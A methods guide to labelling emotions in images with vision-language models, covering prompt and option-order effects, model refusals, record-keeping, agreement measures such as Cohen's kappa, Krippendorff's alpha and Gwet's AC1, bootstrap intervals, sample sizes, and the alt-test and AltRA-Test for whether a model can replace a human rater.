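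This test had one correct answer per photograph, so it gave no credit for judging intensity, which was a large part of the earlier gain. Many researchers who count emotions also want one answer per image, so they should expect a gain closer to the one on photographs. *UEmo-D1* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similarly small differences on images that evoke emotions. For three general-purpose open models, choosing the most probable option instead of reading the usual written answer changed accuracy by -0.2 to +1.5 percentage points.

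They also found that these probabilities were poor guides to accuracy. On the same images, the three models' confidence differed from their accuracy by 24 to 29 percentage points on average. A probability of 0.9 for anger therefore does not mean that nine in ten such images have the reference label anger, and adding up raw probabilities is not a safe way to estimate the share of images with a given label.

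### The list and its order

Bhattacharyya and Wang provided early evidence that the list of emotions given to a model affects its answer. They tested GPT-4o and six smaller open models on images that evoke emotions. Putting the negative emotions first lowered the F1 score of every model family except GPT-4o. Removing the list worsened the performance of every family, even though the researchers matched each free answer to the category closest in meaning. With a list, the models mistook unpleasant images for pleasant ones more often than the reverse, but without one, all except GPT-4o tended to make the opposite mistake.

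These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

Newer studies suggest that label order still affects the answers of newer models. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, tested seven VLMs on general visual tasks. Reversing the list of options changed between 3.5% and 36% of answers on most datasets, and between 30% and 45% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model given three labels in all six possible orders chose the same label every time for only about half of the items.

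There is less evidence on emotions, but it suggests the same. Wu, Wang and colleagues noticed "pronounced sensitivity to option order" in preliminary experiments and shuffled the options from then on. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), changing the order of four emotions lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 7B, an older text-only model, by 3.6 percentage points. Changing the word "Predict" to "Select" lowered it by 3.4 points.

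Listing the options in a fixed order is a particular problem when estimating each emotion's share of the images, because it can favour the same emotion every time. Suppose that a model picks the first of eight options in 10% of cases regardless of the image, and labels the rest correctly. If amusement always comes first and its true share is 20%, its estimated share will be 0.9 × 20% + 10% = 28%. If the researcher shuffles the list for each image, amusement gets only an eighth of the answers chosen by position, and its estimated share falls to 19.25%. Shuffling does not correct individual labels, and it slightly inflates the shares of rare emotions, so an emotion with a true share of 2% would come out at about 3%.

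Averaging the option probabilities over several rotations of the list also addresses order effects in individual labels, but it takes several queries per image. Zhang found that averaging made answers more stable when the list was reversed, but improved accuracy only for some model families. Since the effect of order varies so much between models and tasks, it is worth labelling a few hundred images with the list in its original and reversed order before choosing a method.

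### Definitions, personas and examples

Prompt wording seems to matter less when the model rates one emotion at a time. Nowicki and colleagues tried 13 variations of their rating prompt on two open models. They removed the definition of the emotion, replaced "affective scientist" with other roles such as "psychologist" or "woman", and added a reminder to rate the evoked emotion, not the displayed one. The average correlation with human ratings never varied by more than 0.027 within a model and dataset. The reminder may have done little because the original prompt already asked what an average person would feel, so the result doesn't show that a prompt can leave out whose emotion to label.

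The level of the ratings can also change while their correlation with human ratings stays stable. One variation added an instruction to use the top of the scale sparingly. On one photograph collection, this cut Gemma 3 27B's average error from 1.41 to 1.17 points on a nine-point scale, while its correlation with human ratings fell slightly, from .706 to .696. The same instruction increased the average error of Qwen 2.5 VL 7B. If a researcher counts every image rated above 5 as fearful, an instruction like this could considerably change the share of images counted as fearful without much changing how the images rank.

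Giving a model a persona with a mood disrupts its labels far more than changing the persona's profession. When Bhattacharyya and Wang told models that they were pessimistic and felt especially sad that day, the models assigned nearly all images to negative emotions, most often sadness. An optimistic persona also reduced accuracy, but by less. Stating a mood in effect tells the model which answers to prefer, so it is better to keep moods out of a labelling prompt.

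The effects of worked examples and requests for reasoning vary by model, so they need testing on the one being used. Bhattacharyya and Wang briefly tried giving examples as written image descriptions, but dropped them because they confused models such as LLaVA. Asking for a caption before the emotion helped the LLaVA models, while asking for separate reasoning about foreground and background helped only GPT-4o. The position of the image can also matter. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports higher accuracy on general visual questions when the image comes before the question rather than after it.

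### Refusals and other missing answers

Sometimes a model returns no label. When Nowicki and colleagues sent 1,676 affective images to commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 88 and GPT-4.1 blocked 34. The newer models in the study (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) blocked none.

GPT-4.1 blocked only nudity and sexual content, while Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked corpses, severe injuries and animal carcasses. Because the blocked images were not a random selection, leaving them out can badly distort a count. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images evoke disgust, and a model blocks 60 images, 50 of which evoke disgust. Even if it labels the rest perfectly, it will find disgust in 50 of 940 images, or 5.3%, when the true share is 10%.

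Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. On the largest photograph collection, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 66.9% on the 634 images it did not block. Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.8% on the same images, a lead of 4.9 percentage points. Its score on all 692 images was lower, at 68.5%, because the images that Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked were harder than average. Comparing the models' overall scores would therefore shrink the lead to 1.6 points.

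Researchers should therefore report refusals as a separate category and have people label the refused images, or a random sample of them if there are many. Until they do, the share of disgust can only be given as a range, which in the example is 50 to 110 of the 1,000 images, or 5% to 11%.

Rewording the prompt may reduce refusals. Bhattacharyya and Wang began theirs with "Imagine you are like a human, capable of feeling emotions", because some models otherwise declined to answer. They used that opening for every image. If a researcher rewords the prompt only for refused images, the most extreme images in the collection will be labeled by a different procedure from the rest.

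Refusals, empty replies and answers that can't be parsed need the same care. In *EmoNet-Face*, GPT-4o answered the 25-emotion prompt but refused a longer one with worked examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the longer prompt but returned empty replies to the shorter one. Three more models answered the longer prompt, but the parser could not read their replies. If long or ambiguous replies fail most often, dropping the failed replies removes the difficult images.

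### What to fix and record before labelling

The researcher should choose the prompt, settings and parser using pilot images, then leave them alone. Trying several prompts on the validation sample and keeping the one with the best agreement would make the model look better than it is. For the main run, the record should include:

- the exact model version, and the date of each query
- the full prompt, including any system message, the definitions, the position of the image and the label order used for each item
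- the temperature, number of samples, random seed, reasoning setting, maximum reply length and image resolution
- every raw reply, together with the parser's code and the label it extracted
- every refusal, empty reply, unreadable reply and retry

Raw replies are worth storing because a parser can extract a plausible label from a reply that contains no answer. In the photograph test, Hallmen and colleagues found that a model could reach its output limit while still repeating the list of options. The parser would then take an emotion word from that list as the model's answer. They recommend comparing accuracy on replies that name exactly one emotion with accuracy on all replies, since a large gap suggests that some labels come from the parser rather than the model.

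A repeat run shows how consistent the model's labels are. The researcher can resend a few hundred randomly chosen images on a different day with identical settings, and report the percentage of labels that stay the same. The direction of the changes also matters. If 40 of 500 images change from anger to sadness and 10 change from sadness to anger, 90% of the labels are unchanged, but the share of anger has fallen by 6 percentage points. Repeating the run with the label options in a different order or a paraphrased prompt is also useful, but the researcher should report it separately because it measures sensitivity to the prompt.

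Providers can also discontinue commercial models during a study. *EmoNet-Face* had results for only 1,847 of the 2,500 portraits when the provider of Gemini 2.5 Pro discontinued the version under test. Open-weight models avoid this risk because a researcher can keep a copy. If a commercial model changes partway through a project, it is safest to relabel the whole collection with the new version. If that is too expensive, the researcher should at least use the new version to label the full validation sample and check whether its errors differ from the old version's before combining their labels.

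## Measuring agreement with human raters

Once people and the model have labelled the same validation sample, the researcher can count how often their labels match. The count alone can be misleading because some matches would happen by chance, and good results on common emotions can hide failures on a less common one.

### A worked example

Suppose that people and a model each give one label to 400 memes:

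| Human label | Model: happiness | Model: anger | Model: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 144 | 4 | 12 | 160 |
| Anger | 32 | 40 | 8 | 80 |
| Other | 24 | 4 | 132 | 160 |
| Total | 200 | 48 | 152 | 400 |

The matches are on the diagonal, so raw agreement is

pₒ = (144 + 40 + 132) / 400 = 0.79, or 79%.

Cohen's kappa compares this figure with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ. "Chance" here means that people and the model keep their own label frequencies but assign the labels independently of each other. People use the three labels for 40%, 20% and 40% of the memes, and the model uses them for 50%, 12% and 38%. Multiplying the two frequencies for each label and adding the results gives

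pₑ = 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.12 + 0.40 × 0.38 = 0.376

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.79 − 0.376) / (1 − 0.376) = 0.66.

Kappa is negative if agreement is worse than chance. A kappa of 0.66 means the model achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement in agreement over chance.

Of the 80 memes that human raters labeled as anger, the model labels only 40 as anger and 32 as happiness. Overall, it labels 12% of the memes as anger, compared with 20% for the raters.

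### Precision, recall and F1

Separate scores for each emotion show the problem. Precision is the proportion of the model's anger labels that match the human label, here 40 of 48. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the proportion of memes labeled angry by people that the model also labels angry, here 40 of 80. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Emotion | Precision | Recall | F1 | Human share | Model share |
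|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 72% | 90% | 0.80 | 40% | 50% |
| Anger | 83% | 50% | 0.63 | 20% | 12% |
| Other | 87% | 83% | 0.85 | 40% | 38% |

Dividing recall by precision gives the model's share as a fraction of the human share. For anger this is 0.50 / 0.83 = 0.6, which matches the model's 12% divided by the human raters' 20%. A model is under-reporting an emotion when its recall is well below its precision, and over-reporting it when its recall is well above.

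F1 and kappa don't show whether a model overcounts or undercounts an emotion. If a model reports 12% anger where people report 20%, swapping all their labels would reverse the error but leave raw agreement, kappa and every F1 score unchanged. Researchers who want to count emotions should therefore publish the full table of model labels against human labels, or at least precision and recall separately. The same table is also the starting point for correcting the model's 12% figure.

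Many studies also report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each emotion, which is 0.76 here. It gives every emotion equal weight, so if an emotion is very rare, a few images can change the average noticeably.

### More than two raters

Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters per item by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If nⱼ of the n raters choose category j, the agreement on that item is

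Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

a formula that *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) also uses. Three raters who answer anger, anger and fear have an agreement of 2/6, since one of the three possible pairs agrees. The average over all items is pₒ.

Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement by pooling everyone's labels and adding up the squared share of each label. In the meme example, the pooled shares are 45% happiness, 16% anger and 39% other, so pₑ = 0.2025 + 0.0256 + 0.1521 = 0.380 and kappa is again 0.66. Cohen's kappa is slightly higher (0.663 against 0.661) because its chance term shrinks when the model's label frequencies differ from people's. At the same raw agreement, a model that gets the shares wrong therefore does slightly better on Cohen's kappa.

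Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, 0.21 in the example. Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random without replacement from the pool of 800 differ. It is (1 − 0.380) × 800/799 = 0.621, so alpha is 1 − 0.21/0.621 = 0.66.

With complete data, the choice between alpha and Fleiss' kappa hardly matters. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) simulated 81 combinations of sample size, number of raters, number of categories and level of agreement, and found no considerable difference between the two measures. The choice matters much more when ratings are missing, because Fleiss' kappa has to drop every item that any rater skipped, while alpha keeps any item with at least two ratings. When Zapf and colleagues deleted half the ratings at random, alpha stayed within 1% of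 the true value, but Fleiss' kappa was about a quarter too low. If raters skip the hardest images, however, alpha will overstate agreement too, because the remaining ratings are mostly of easier images.

A single agreement coefficient for five human raters and a model can hide the model's disagreement with people, because only five of the 15 pairs of raters include the model. If people agree with each other on 80% of images and with the model on only 40%, the pooled figure is still 67%. Averaging the model's agreement with each person separately from the agreement between people shows this difference.

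### Ratings

Ordinary kappa treats ratings of 6 and 7 as no closer than ratings of 0 and 7. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The usual quadratic version gives two ratings k and l a credit of

1 − ((k − l) / (highest − lowest))²,

which is the weighting in *PrivDev* (2026), a software-privacy study. On a scale from 0 to 7, ratings of 6 and 7 get a credit of 0.98, and ratings of 0 and 7 get none. Weighted kappa then uses average credit in place of raw agreement, both observed and expected by chance.

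Suppose a person and a model rate the anger in 100 memes as absent (0), mild (1) or strong (2), and each uses those ratings 60, 20 and 20 times. They give the same rating to 76 memes, differ by one step on 20 and differ by two steps on 4. Unweighted kappa is (0.76 − 0.44) / 0.56 = 0.57. The average squared difference is (20 × 1 + 4 × 4) / 100 = 0.36, compared with 1.28 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.36/1.28 = 0.72. Both scores come from the same ratings, so a weighted score from one study can't be compared with an unweighted score from another.

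Correlation is a common alternative to weighted kappa, but a model that rates every image two points higher than people do correlates perfectly with them, while its weighted kappa falls. For more than two raters, Krippendorff's alpha can also use squared differences.

Some studies report only the spread of the ratings. In the EMOTIC dataset, Kosti and colleagues found that ratings of the same person had an average standard deviation of 1.04 for valence, 1.57 for arousal and 1.84 for dominance, on a scale from 1 to 10, so raters evidently agreed least on dominance. However, a small standard deviation doesn't prove that raters can tell images apart, because they could also produce one by all choosing the middle of the scale for every image.

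### Several labels per image

If raters can choose several emotions, the most informative approach is usually to treat each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate kappa, precision and recall for it. A single score for the whole set of labels requires a rule for partial matches. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) compares the main rules.

Suppose the list has eight emotions, and one rater chooses anger and sadness while another chooses only anger. Hamming agreement is the proportion of the eight yes-or-no decisions that match, 7/8. The Jaccard index ignores emotions that neither rater chose and divides the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels chosen, giving 1/2. MASI multiplies the Jaccard index by a factor that penalizes imperfect matches. This factor is 2/3 when one set contains the other, so MASI is 1/3. None of these scores corrects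 for chance agreement, but alpha can do so using the corresponding distances.

A long list of labels can easily inflate Hamming agreement. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators labelled four news sentences using 31 types of bias, 20 of which nobody chose. Hamming agreement was 0.91 with the full list and 0.76 with only the 11 types in use. Their chance-corrected coefficient, which closely resembles alpha, was 0.23 with both lists. Four sentences are far too few to judge the annotators, but the same arithmetic applies to a list of 26 or 40 emotions.

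Menzner and Leidner also show that this coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for each label, with weights of 2p(1 − p), where p is how often raters choose the label. An emotion chosen 2% of the time gets about an eighth of the weight of one chosen 20% of the time, so a good overall score is weak evidence of good agreement on rare emotions.

The choice of measure depends mainly on the form of the labels:

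| Labels | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| One per image, two sets of labels | Cohen's kappa |
| One per image, more raters, none missing | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| One per image, some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Intensity ratings | Weighted kappa for two raters, alpha with squared differences for more |
| Several per image | Kappa for each emotion, or alpha with a Jaccard or MASI distance |
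| Any of these, when one emotion matters | Precision and recall for that emotion |

### Why rare emotions lower kappa

Suppose that people and a model each mark 20 of 1,000 images as disgust, and 10 of those are the same images. They disagree on only 20 images, so raw agreement is 98%. But two raters who almost always say "no" would agree nearly as often by chance:

pₑ = 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.961

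κ = (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961) = 0.49.

If each had marked 500 images and the number of disagreements had stayed the same, pₑ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.96. Kappa can be low even when agreement is very high, which statisticians call the kappa paradox.

High agreement with a low kappa looks less paradoxical when compared with the result for a model that never answers "disgust". That model also agrees with people on 98% of the images, because its only errors are the 20 that people labeled "disgust", but its kappa is exactly 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 for the same reason, in samples where one of two human annotators gave every item the same answer. The zero means that the answers contain no evidence that the annotator could tell the two classes apart, but it doesn't prove that the annotator was careless.

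A harder problem is that kappa can change even when the model's error rates do not. Suppose a model finds 90% of the images that evoke an emotion and wrongly includes 5% of the rest. If half of the images evoke the emotion, kappa is 0.85. If only 2% do, kappa falls to 0.40 because false alarms outnumber hits: in 1,000 images, the model correctly marks 18 and wrongly marks 49. The lower score fairly describes those labels, but it does not mean that the model has become less able to recognise the emotion. Kappa scores for different emotions or collections should therefore be reported with the share of images that human raters labelled with each emotion.

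### The dispute over chance correction

Critics of kappa object to how it defines chance agreement. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes the statistician Kilem Gwet's argument that it is unacceptable to calculate this as though every rating were a random guess. His alternative, AC1, assumes that raters are certain about some items and guess on others.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, set out the derivation for a yes-or-no question. If π is the average share of "yes" answers, Gwet estimates the proportion of items that involve guessing as 4π(1 − π), which is highest when the answers are evenly split. Half of the guesses agree by luck, so pₑ is 2π(1 − π). With K categories, it becomes

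pₑ = Σ πⱼ(1 − πⱼ) / (K − 1).

For the 400 memes, the chance agreement used in AC1 is (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.16 × 0.84 + 0.39 × 0.61) / 2 = 0.310, so AC1 is (0.79 − 0.310) / (1 − 0.310) = 0.70. This is close to kappa because none of the three categories is rare. For disgust in the previous example, AC1 is 0.98 but kappa is 0.49.

Gwet's AgreeStat chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* presents AC1 as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to an unstable kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that AC1 resists the paradox because it reverses the correction for chance. With two categories, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of ratings in one category, but this is the rate at which two independent raters would disagree. As a category becomes rarer, chance agreement becomes more likely, yet AC1 subtracts less for it. In their example, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of items and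 disagree on 20%, the most that those frequencies allow. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

Menzner and Leidner found the same behaviour in simulations. When simulated annotators assigned each label at random with a 20% probability, regardless of the item, AC1 averaged 0.53 and the alpha-like coefficient averaged −0.01.

*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compares agreement measures on a million two-by-two tables and finds that AC1 does well and kappa poorly. But it judges them against a coefficient called G, which equals 2pₒ − 1 and so is only raw agreement on a different scale. A measure that stays close to raw agreement was bound to do well. Defenders of kappa such as Helena Kraemer argue that high reliability is hard to achieve in a very uniform population, whatever the measure. On this view, kappa can be low because the collection gives raters few chances to show that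 they can recognise the rare category.

The case against AC1 as the main measure is stronger for counting emotions. The model that finds half of the disgust images and the model that never finds any both have an AC1 of 0.98, while kappa and recall clearly separate them. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting others as a check, along with raw agreement and how common each label is. This is sensible because a researcher with a rare category could otherwise choose between reporting 0.49 and 0.98.

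### Verbal grades

Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. It calls values of zero or below poor, those above zero and up to 0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted the divisions were arbitrary but thought them a useful guideline.

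A shared vocabulary has some value, but the words suggest a judgment that the coefficient alone doesn't justify. The meme model's agreement counts as "substantial" even though the model misses half of the anger cases. Zapf and colleagues advise caution with any general cut-off because the coefficients depend strongly on how common the categories are.

Applying the grades to AC1 is harder to defend, since AC1 is usually higher than kappa for the same labels. Graded by AC1, even the model that never answers "disgust" is almost perfect. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), annotators agreed on 95% of items on average. This agreement is graded "moderate" by kappa but "nearly perfect" by AC1, which was 0.945. Vach and Gerke trace the practice of grading AC1 this way to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), a study of personality-disorder diagnoses by Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran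 and colleagues, including Gwet.

### Comparing the model with people

How well people agree with one another on the same task is a better standard for a model's score than a verbal grade such as "fair" or "substantial". In EMOTIC, five annotators could label each person with any of 26 emotions, and Fleiss' kappa averaged about 0.3. A model that agreed with those annotators at 0.3 would be doing about as well as they did, but the same score would be poor on a task where people reach 0.8.

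Comparing model-human agreement with human-human agreement only works if both figures use the same images, list of emotions and coefficient. Both should also use the same kind of reference label. Many studies compare the model with the majority label but compare people with each other individually, which favours the model because a majority label is less noisy than one person's label.

Suppose that there are two possible labels, and each rater independently gives an image's typical label 80% of the time. The agreement rates are then:

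| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One rater with another | 68% |
| One rater with the majority of three others | 74% |
| One rater with a majority of three that includes that rater | 84% |

A model as good as one rater would score 74% against the majority of three people. Comparing that score with the 68% agreement between two raters would make the model look better than a person. Comparing it with the last row would make the model look worse, because each person's own vote helps to decide the majority. The fair comparison is to leave out one rater at a time and score both that rater and the model against the majority of the others. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *ALTRA-TEST* that even a person would not score perfectly against a majority label, so a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would get.

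In *EmoTrace-Bench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether AI-generated videos expressed a given emotion. On 224 test videos, two human annotators agreed 81.7% of the time (kappa 0.54), and the model agreed with the annotators' consensus 84.7% of the time (kappa 0.59). These scores aren't directly comparable, because 41 videos had no consensus label at that stage, which matches the 18.3% on which the annotators disagreed. The model's score therefore leaves out the videos that people found hardest, while the human score includes them.

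Senior annotators then reviewed the labels without seeing the model's answers and settled the labels for those 41 videos. The model agreed with 90.2% of the reviewed labels (kappa 0.76). This is better evidence for the model because its score no longer benefits from the missing videos. The comparable human score would be each annotator's agreement with the same reviewed labels, based on their original answers.

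### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

A model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, though researchers often assume it can't. Two of the invented raters above agree 68% of the time, but a model that always gave the typical label would agree with each of them 80% of the time. The model's agreement is higher because only one person's lapses and personal quirks can cause a mismatch, instead of two people's.

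Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators labelled items using the same underlying probabilities but with independent random variation. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels then labelled 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the average kappa was 0.16 between the two annotators and about 0.35 between the model and the annotators.

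The advantage depended on the model having the information the annotators used. In further simulations, Richie and colleagues based the annotators' answers partly on a second variable that was not available to the model. When that variable had enough influence on the answers, the model fell below human-human agreement. The same could happen with a VLM that lacks the background needed to interpret the joke in a meme.

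A model that scores above human-human agreement is close to the typical human answer. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the model identifies emotions better than people do, because the typical answer can be wrong about what a meme's maker intended. Human-human agreement is also easy to exceed when raters hardly agree at all. When raters agree reasonably well, formal tests can establish whether the model could replace one of them.

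### Confidence intervals

An agreement score from a sample needs a confidence interval, and the easiest way to get one is the bootstrap. For the 400 memes, a researcher would:

1. draw 400 memes at random from the sample, putting each one back so that it can be drawn again
2. keep all the human and model labels for each drawn meme together, and recalculate the score
3. repeat this several thousand times
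4. take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores

This gives a kappa of 0.66 with an interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.73. Recall for anger is much less certain, at about 39% to 61%, because it depends on only 80 memes. In the disgust example, kappa is 0.49 with an interval of about 0.3 to 0.7, which runs from "fair" to "substantial" even though the sample has 1,000 images.

Software doesn't always compute confidence intervals by resampling whole items. Many programs use a standard variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, which Gwet argues is invalid for confidence intervals in *Large sample variance of Fleiss' generalized kappa*. Zapf and colleagues found that intervals from such a formula missed the true value too often, even with 1,000 items. Bootstrap intervals contained it close to the intended 95% of the time, especially with 200 items or more. They also tested Krippendorff's bootstrap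 for alpha, which resamples pairs of labels instead of whole items. In a test with 100 items, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. A popular add-on for the statistics packages SAS and SPSS uses Krippendorff's version, so it helps to check which bootstrap a program uses.

To compare the model with people, the researcher should calculate both scores on each resample and record the difference, as Hallmen and colleagues did with their portraits. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is less precise because it doesn't account for the fact that a resample with many difficult images tends to lower both scores. Resampling only the images also treats the raters as fixed, so the interval describes agreement with those particular people. With two or three raters, it is a poor guide to how well the model would agree with others.

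### How many images a rare emotion needs

The sample size depends on how many images belong to the emotion. To estimate recall r to within d on either side with 95% confidence, when the emotion has a share s, a researcher needs about

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / (d² × s)

images. If recall is near 50% and the target is plus or minus 10 percentage points, the sample must contain about 96 images that people assign to the emotion. That takes around 480 randomly chosen images for an emotion with a share of 20%, 1,900 for one with 5%, and 4,800 for one with 2%. Accepting plus or minus 15 points reduces the last figure to about 2,100.

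Sample sizes from other fields can be misleading for emotion labels. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of medical scans, used a published table for kappa to choose a sample size of 59 cases. A random sample of 59 images would contain about one example of an emotion that appears in 2% of images.

If the researcher over-samples likely examples to reduce these numbers, the bootstrap should resample the over-sampled images separately from the rest and apply the weights each time.

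## Testing whether the model can replace a rater

An agreement score shows how close a model comes to human raters, but not whether that is close enough. Replacement tests give a yes-or-no answer by checking whether the model does about as well as another rater from the same pool would, with some allowance for the model's much lower cost.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison between a model and a left-out rater into a formal test. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. The test, known as the alt-test, has five steps:

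1. Leave out one rater. On each item, score the model by the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label, and score the left-out rater in the same way.
2. Calculate ρ_model, the share of items on which the model scores at least as high as the rater, and ρ_rater, the share on which the rater scores at least as high as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test H₀: ρ_model ≤ ρ_rater − ε against H₁: ρ_model > ρ_rater − ε, where ε is the margin for the model's lower cost.
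4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate ω, which is the share of raters for whom the test rejects H₀. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Suppose raters A and B label a meme as anger, rater C labels it as sadness, and the model answers anger. With C left out, the model matches both remaining raters and C matches neither, so the model is closer to them. With A left out, the model and A each match one of the two remaining raters, so they tie. The same happens with B left out.

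Over 100 memes, the results might be:

| Rater left out | Rater closer | Model closer | Tied | p-value at ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 4 | 82 | 0.12 |
| B | 14 | 8 | 78 | 0.03 |
| C | 8 | 16 | 76 | below 0.001 |

The p-values come from a one-sided paired t-test. Each meme gets a value d of 1 if the rater is closer, −1 if the model is closer and 0 for a tie, and

t = (mean of d − ε) / (s / √n),

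where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of memes. For rater B, this is (0.06 − 0.15) / (0.47 / 10) = −1.9.

Testing three raters gives the model three chances to win by luck. Calderon and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of m with

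(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m).

For three raters, the correction's thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The largest p-value within its threshold counts as a win, and so do all smaller ones. Here only C's p-value qualifies, so ω is 1/3 and the model fails. Without the correction, B's would also have counted and the model would have passed.

With 200 memes and the same proportions, the p-value for B falls to 0.003 and the model passes with ω = 2/3. A win means only that the model is not worse than the rater by more than the margin, so the model counts as beating B even though B is closer to the other raters on 14% of the memes and the model on only 8%.

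### Choosing the margin

Ties cancel out in the difference between ρ_rater and ρ_model, so a margin of 0.15 allows the share of items on which the rater is closer to exceed the model's share by up to 15 percentage points. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, arguing that a model saves more money when it replaces an expensive rater. They also advise a smaller margin when raters agree poorly.

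This makes the test most lenient where the human labels are likely to be best. That may be reasonable for someone with a fixed budget, but it is a judgment about cost, not accuracy. The choice of margin can also decide the result. In the example with 100 memes, the model beats only one rater at a margin of 0.1 or 0.15, but all three at 0.2. In real data, Calderon and colleagues found that nearly all models failed at margins below 0.05 and nearly all passed at margins above 0.3. A researcher should therefore choose and justify the margin before seeing the results.

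### Results and the problem of ties

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models, all now outdated, on ten datasets. With plain prompts, at least one model passed on eight. None of the ten involved emotions in images, but one consisted of photographs of skin lesions rated by students. On that dataset, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six students and GPT-4o beat none, even though their correlations with the human ratings were similar (0.73 and 0.67). All the models passed on colour features but struggled with shape, so a pass on one question is weak evidence of a pass on another. A model could likewise pass on a list of emotions as a whole but fail on anger.

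Testing each emotion separately would reveal this, but rare emotions produce many ties. If 2% of images evoke disgust, a model that never answers "disgust" ties with the left-out rater on nearly every image and passes easily. Calderon and colleagues describe the same problem in a set of summaries to which people gave the top score 89% of the time. Their remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that every label counts equally. In the disgust example, the disgust images would then carry half of the total weight, so the model would fail.

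Ties also inflate the average of ρ_model over all raters, the test's recommended measure for comparing models. In the meme example, this average is 0.88, although the model is strictly closer than the left-out rater on only 9% of memes on average.

### AltRA-Test

The alt-test needs the same raters to label many of the same items, at least 30 each. Crowdsourced datasets often split the labeling among hundreds of people or do not record who gave which label. In November 2026, Omar and colleagues, including all three inventors of the alt-test, published AltRA-Test, which only needs each item to have at least three human labels, from any raters.

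AltRA-Test compares two panels. On each bootstrap sample of items, it picks three human labels per item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for this all-human panel. It then replaces one of the three labels on each item with the model's and calculates alpha again for the mixed panel. After several hundred repetitions, it tests

H₀: R_mixed + ε ≤ R_human against H₁: R_mixed + ε > R_human,

where R is the panel's alpha. The model passes if R_mixed − R_human + ε is above zero at the 5th percentile of the repetitions.

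For panels of three, the default margin is ε = 0.1 × (1 − R_human), so the model may increase disagreement by up to 10%. If people agree at 0.50, the margin is 0.05 and agreement in the mixed panel may fall to 0.45. The model's own agreement with people, a, can be lower than 0.45 because one of the three pairs in a mixed panel is still a pair of people. If the model uses each label as often as people do, R_mixed is (0.50 + 2a) / 3, so an a of 0.425 is enough to reach 0.45, before allowing for sampling error.

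Omar and colleagues tested the method on simulated labels, for which they knew the true answers. With 200 items, models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones about 1%. With 100 items, the more accurate models passed 88% of the time. When questions had only two possible answers, the more accurate models passed only 82% of the time even with 200 items, so checking one emotion at a time takes more images. When Omar and colleagues set both tests to the same low rate of false passes, AltRA-Test accepted more of the good models than the alt-test did.

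They then ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt for that dataset. The 47% figure is probably too high, because trying several prompts on the same items gives a model several chances to pass.

The FER+ dataset has photographs of facial expressions with eight possible labels. Agreement among the human raters was 0.51, so the margin is about 0.05. Replacing one person's labels with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.54. Using any of the five open-weight models instead lowered it to 0.42 or less, well outside the margin.

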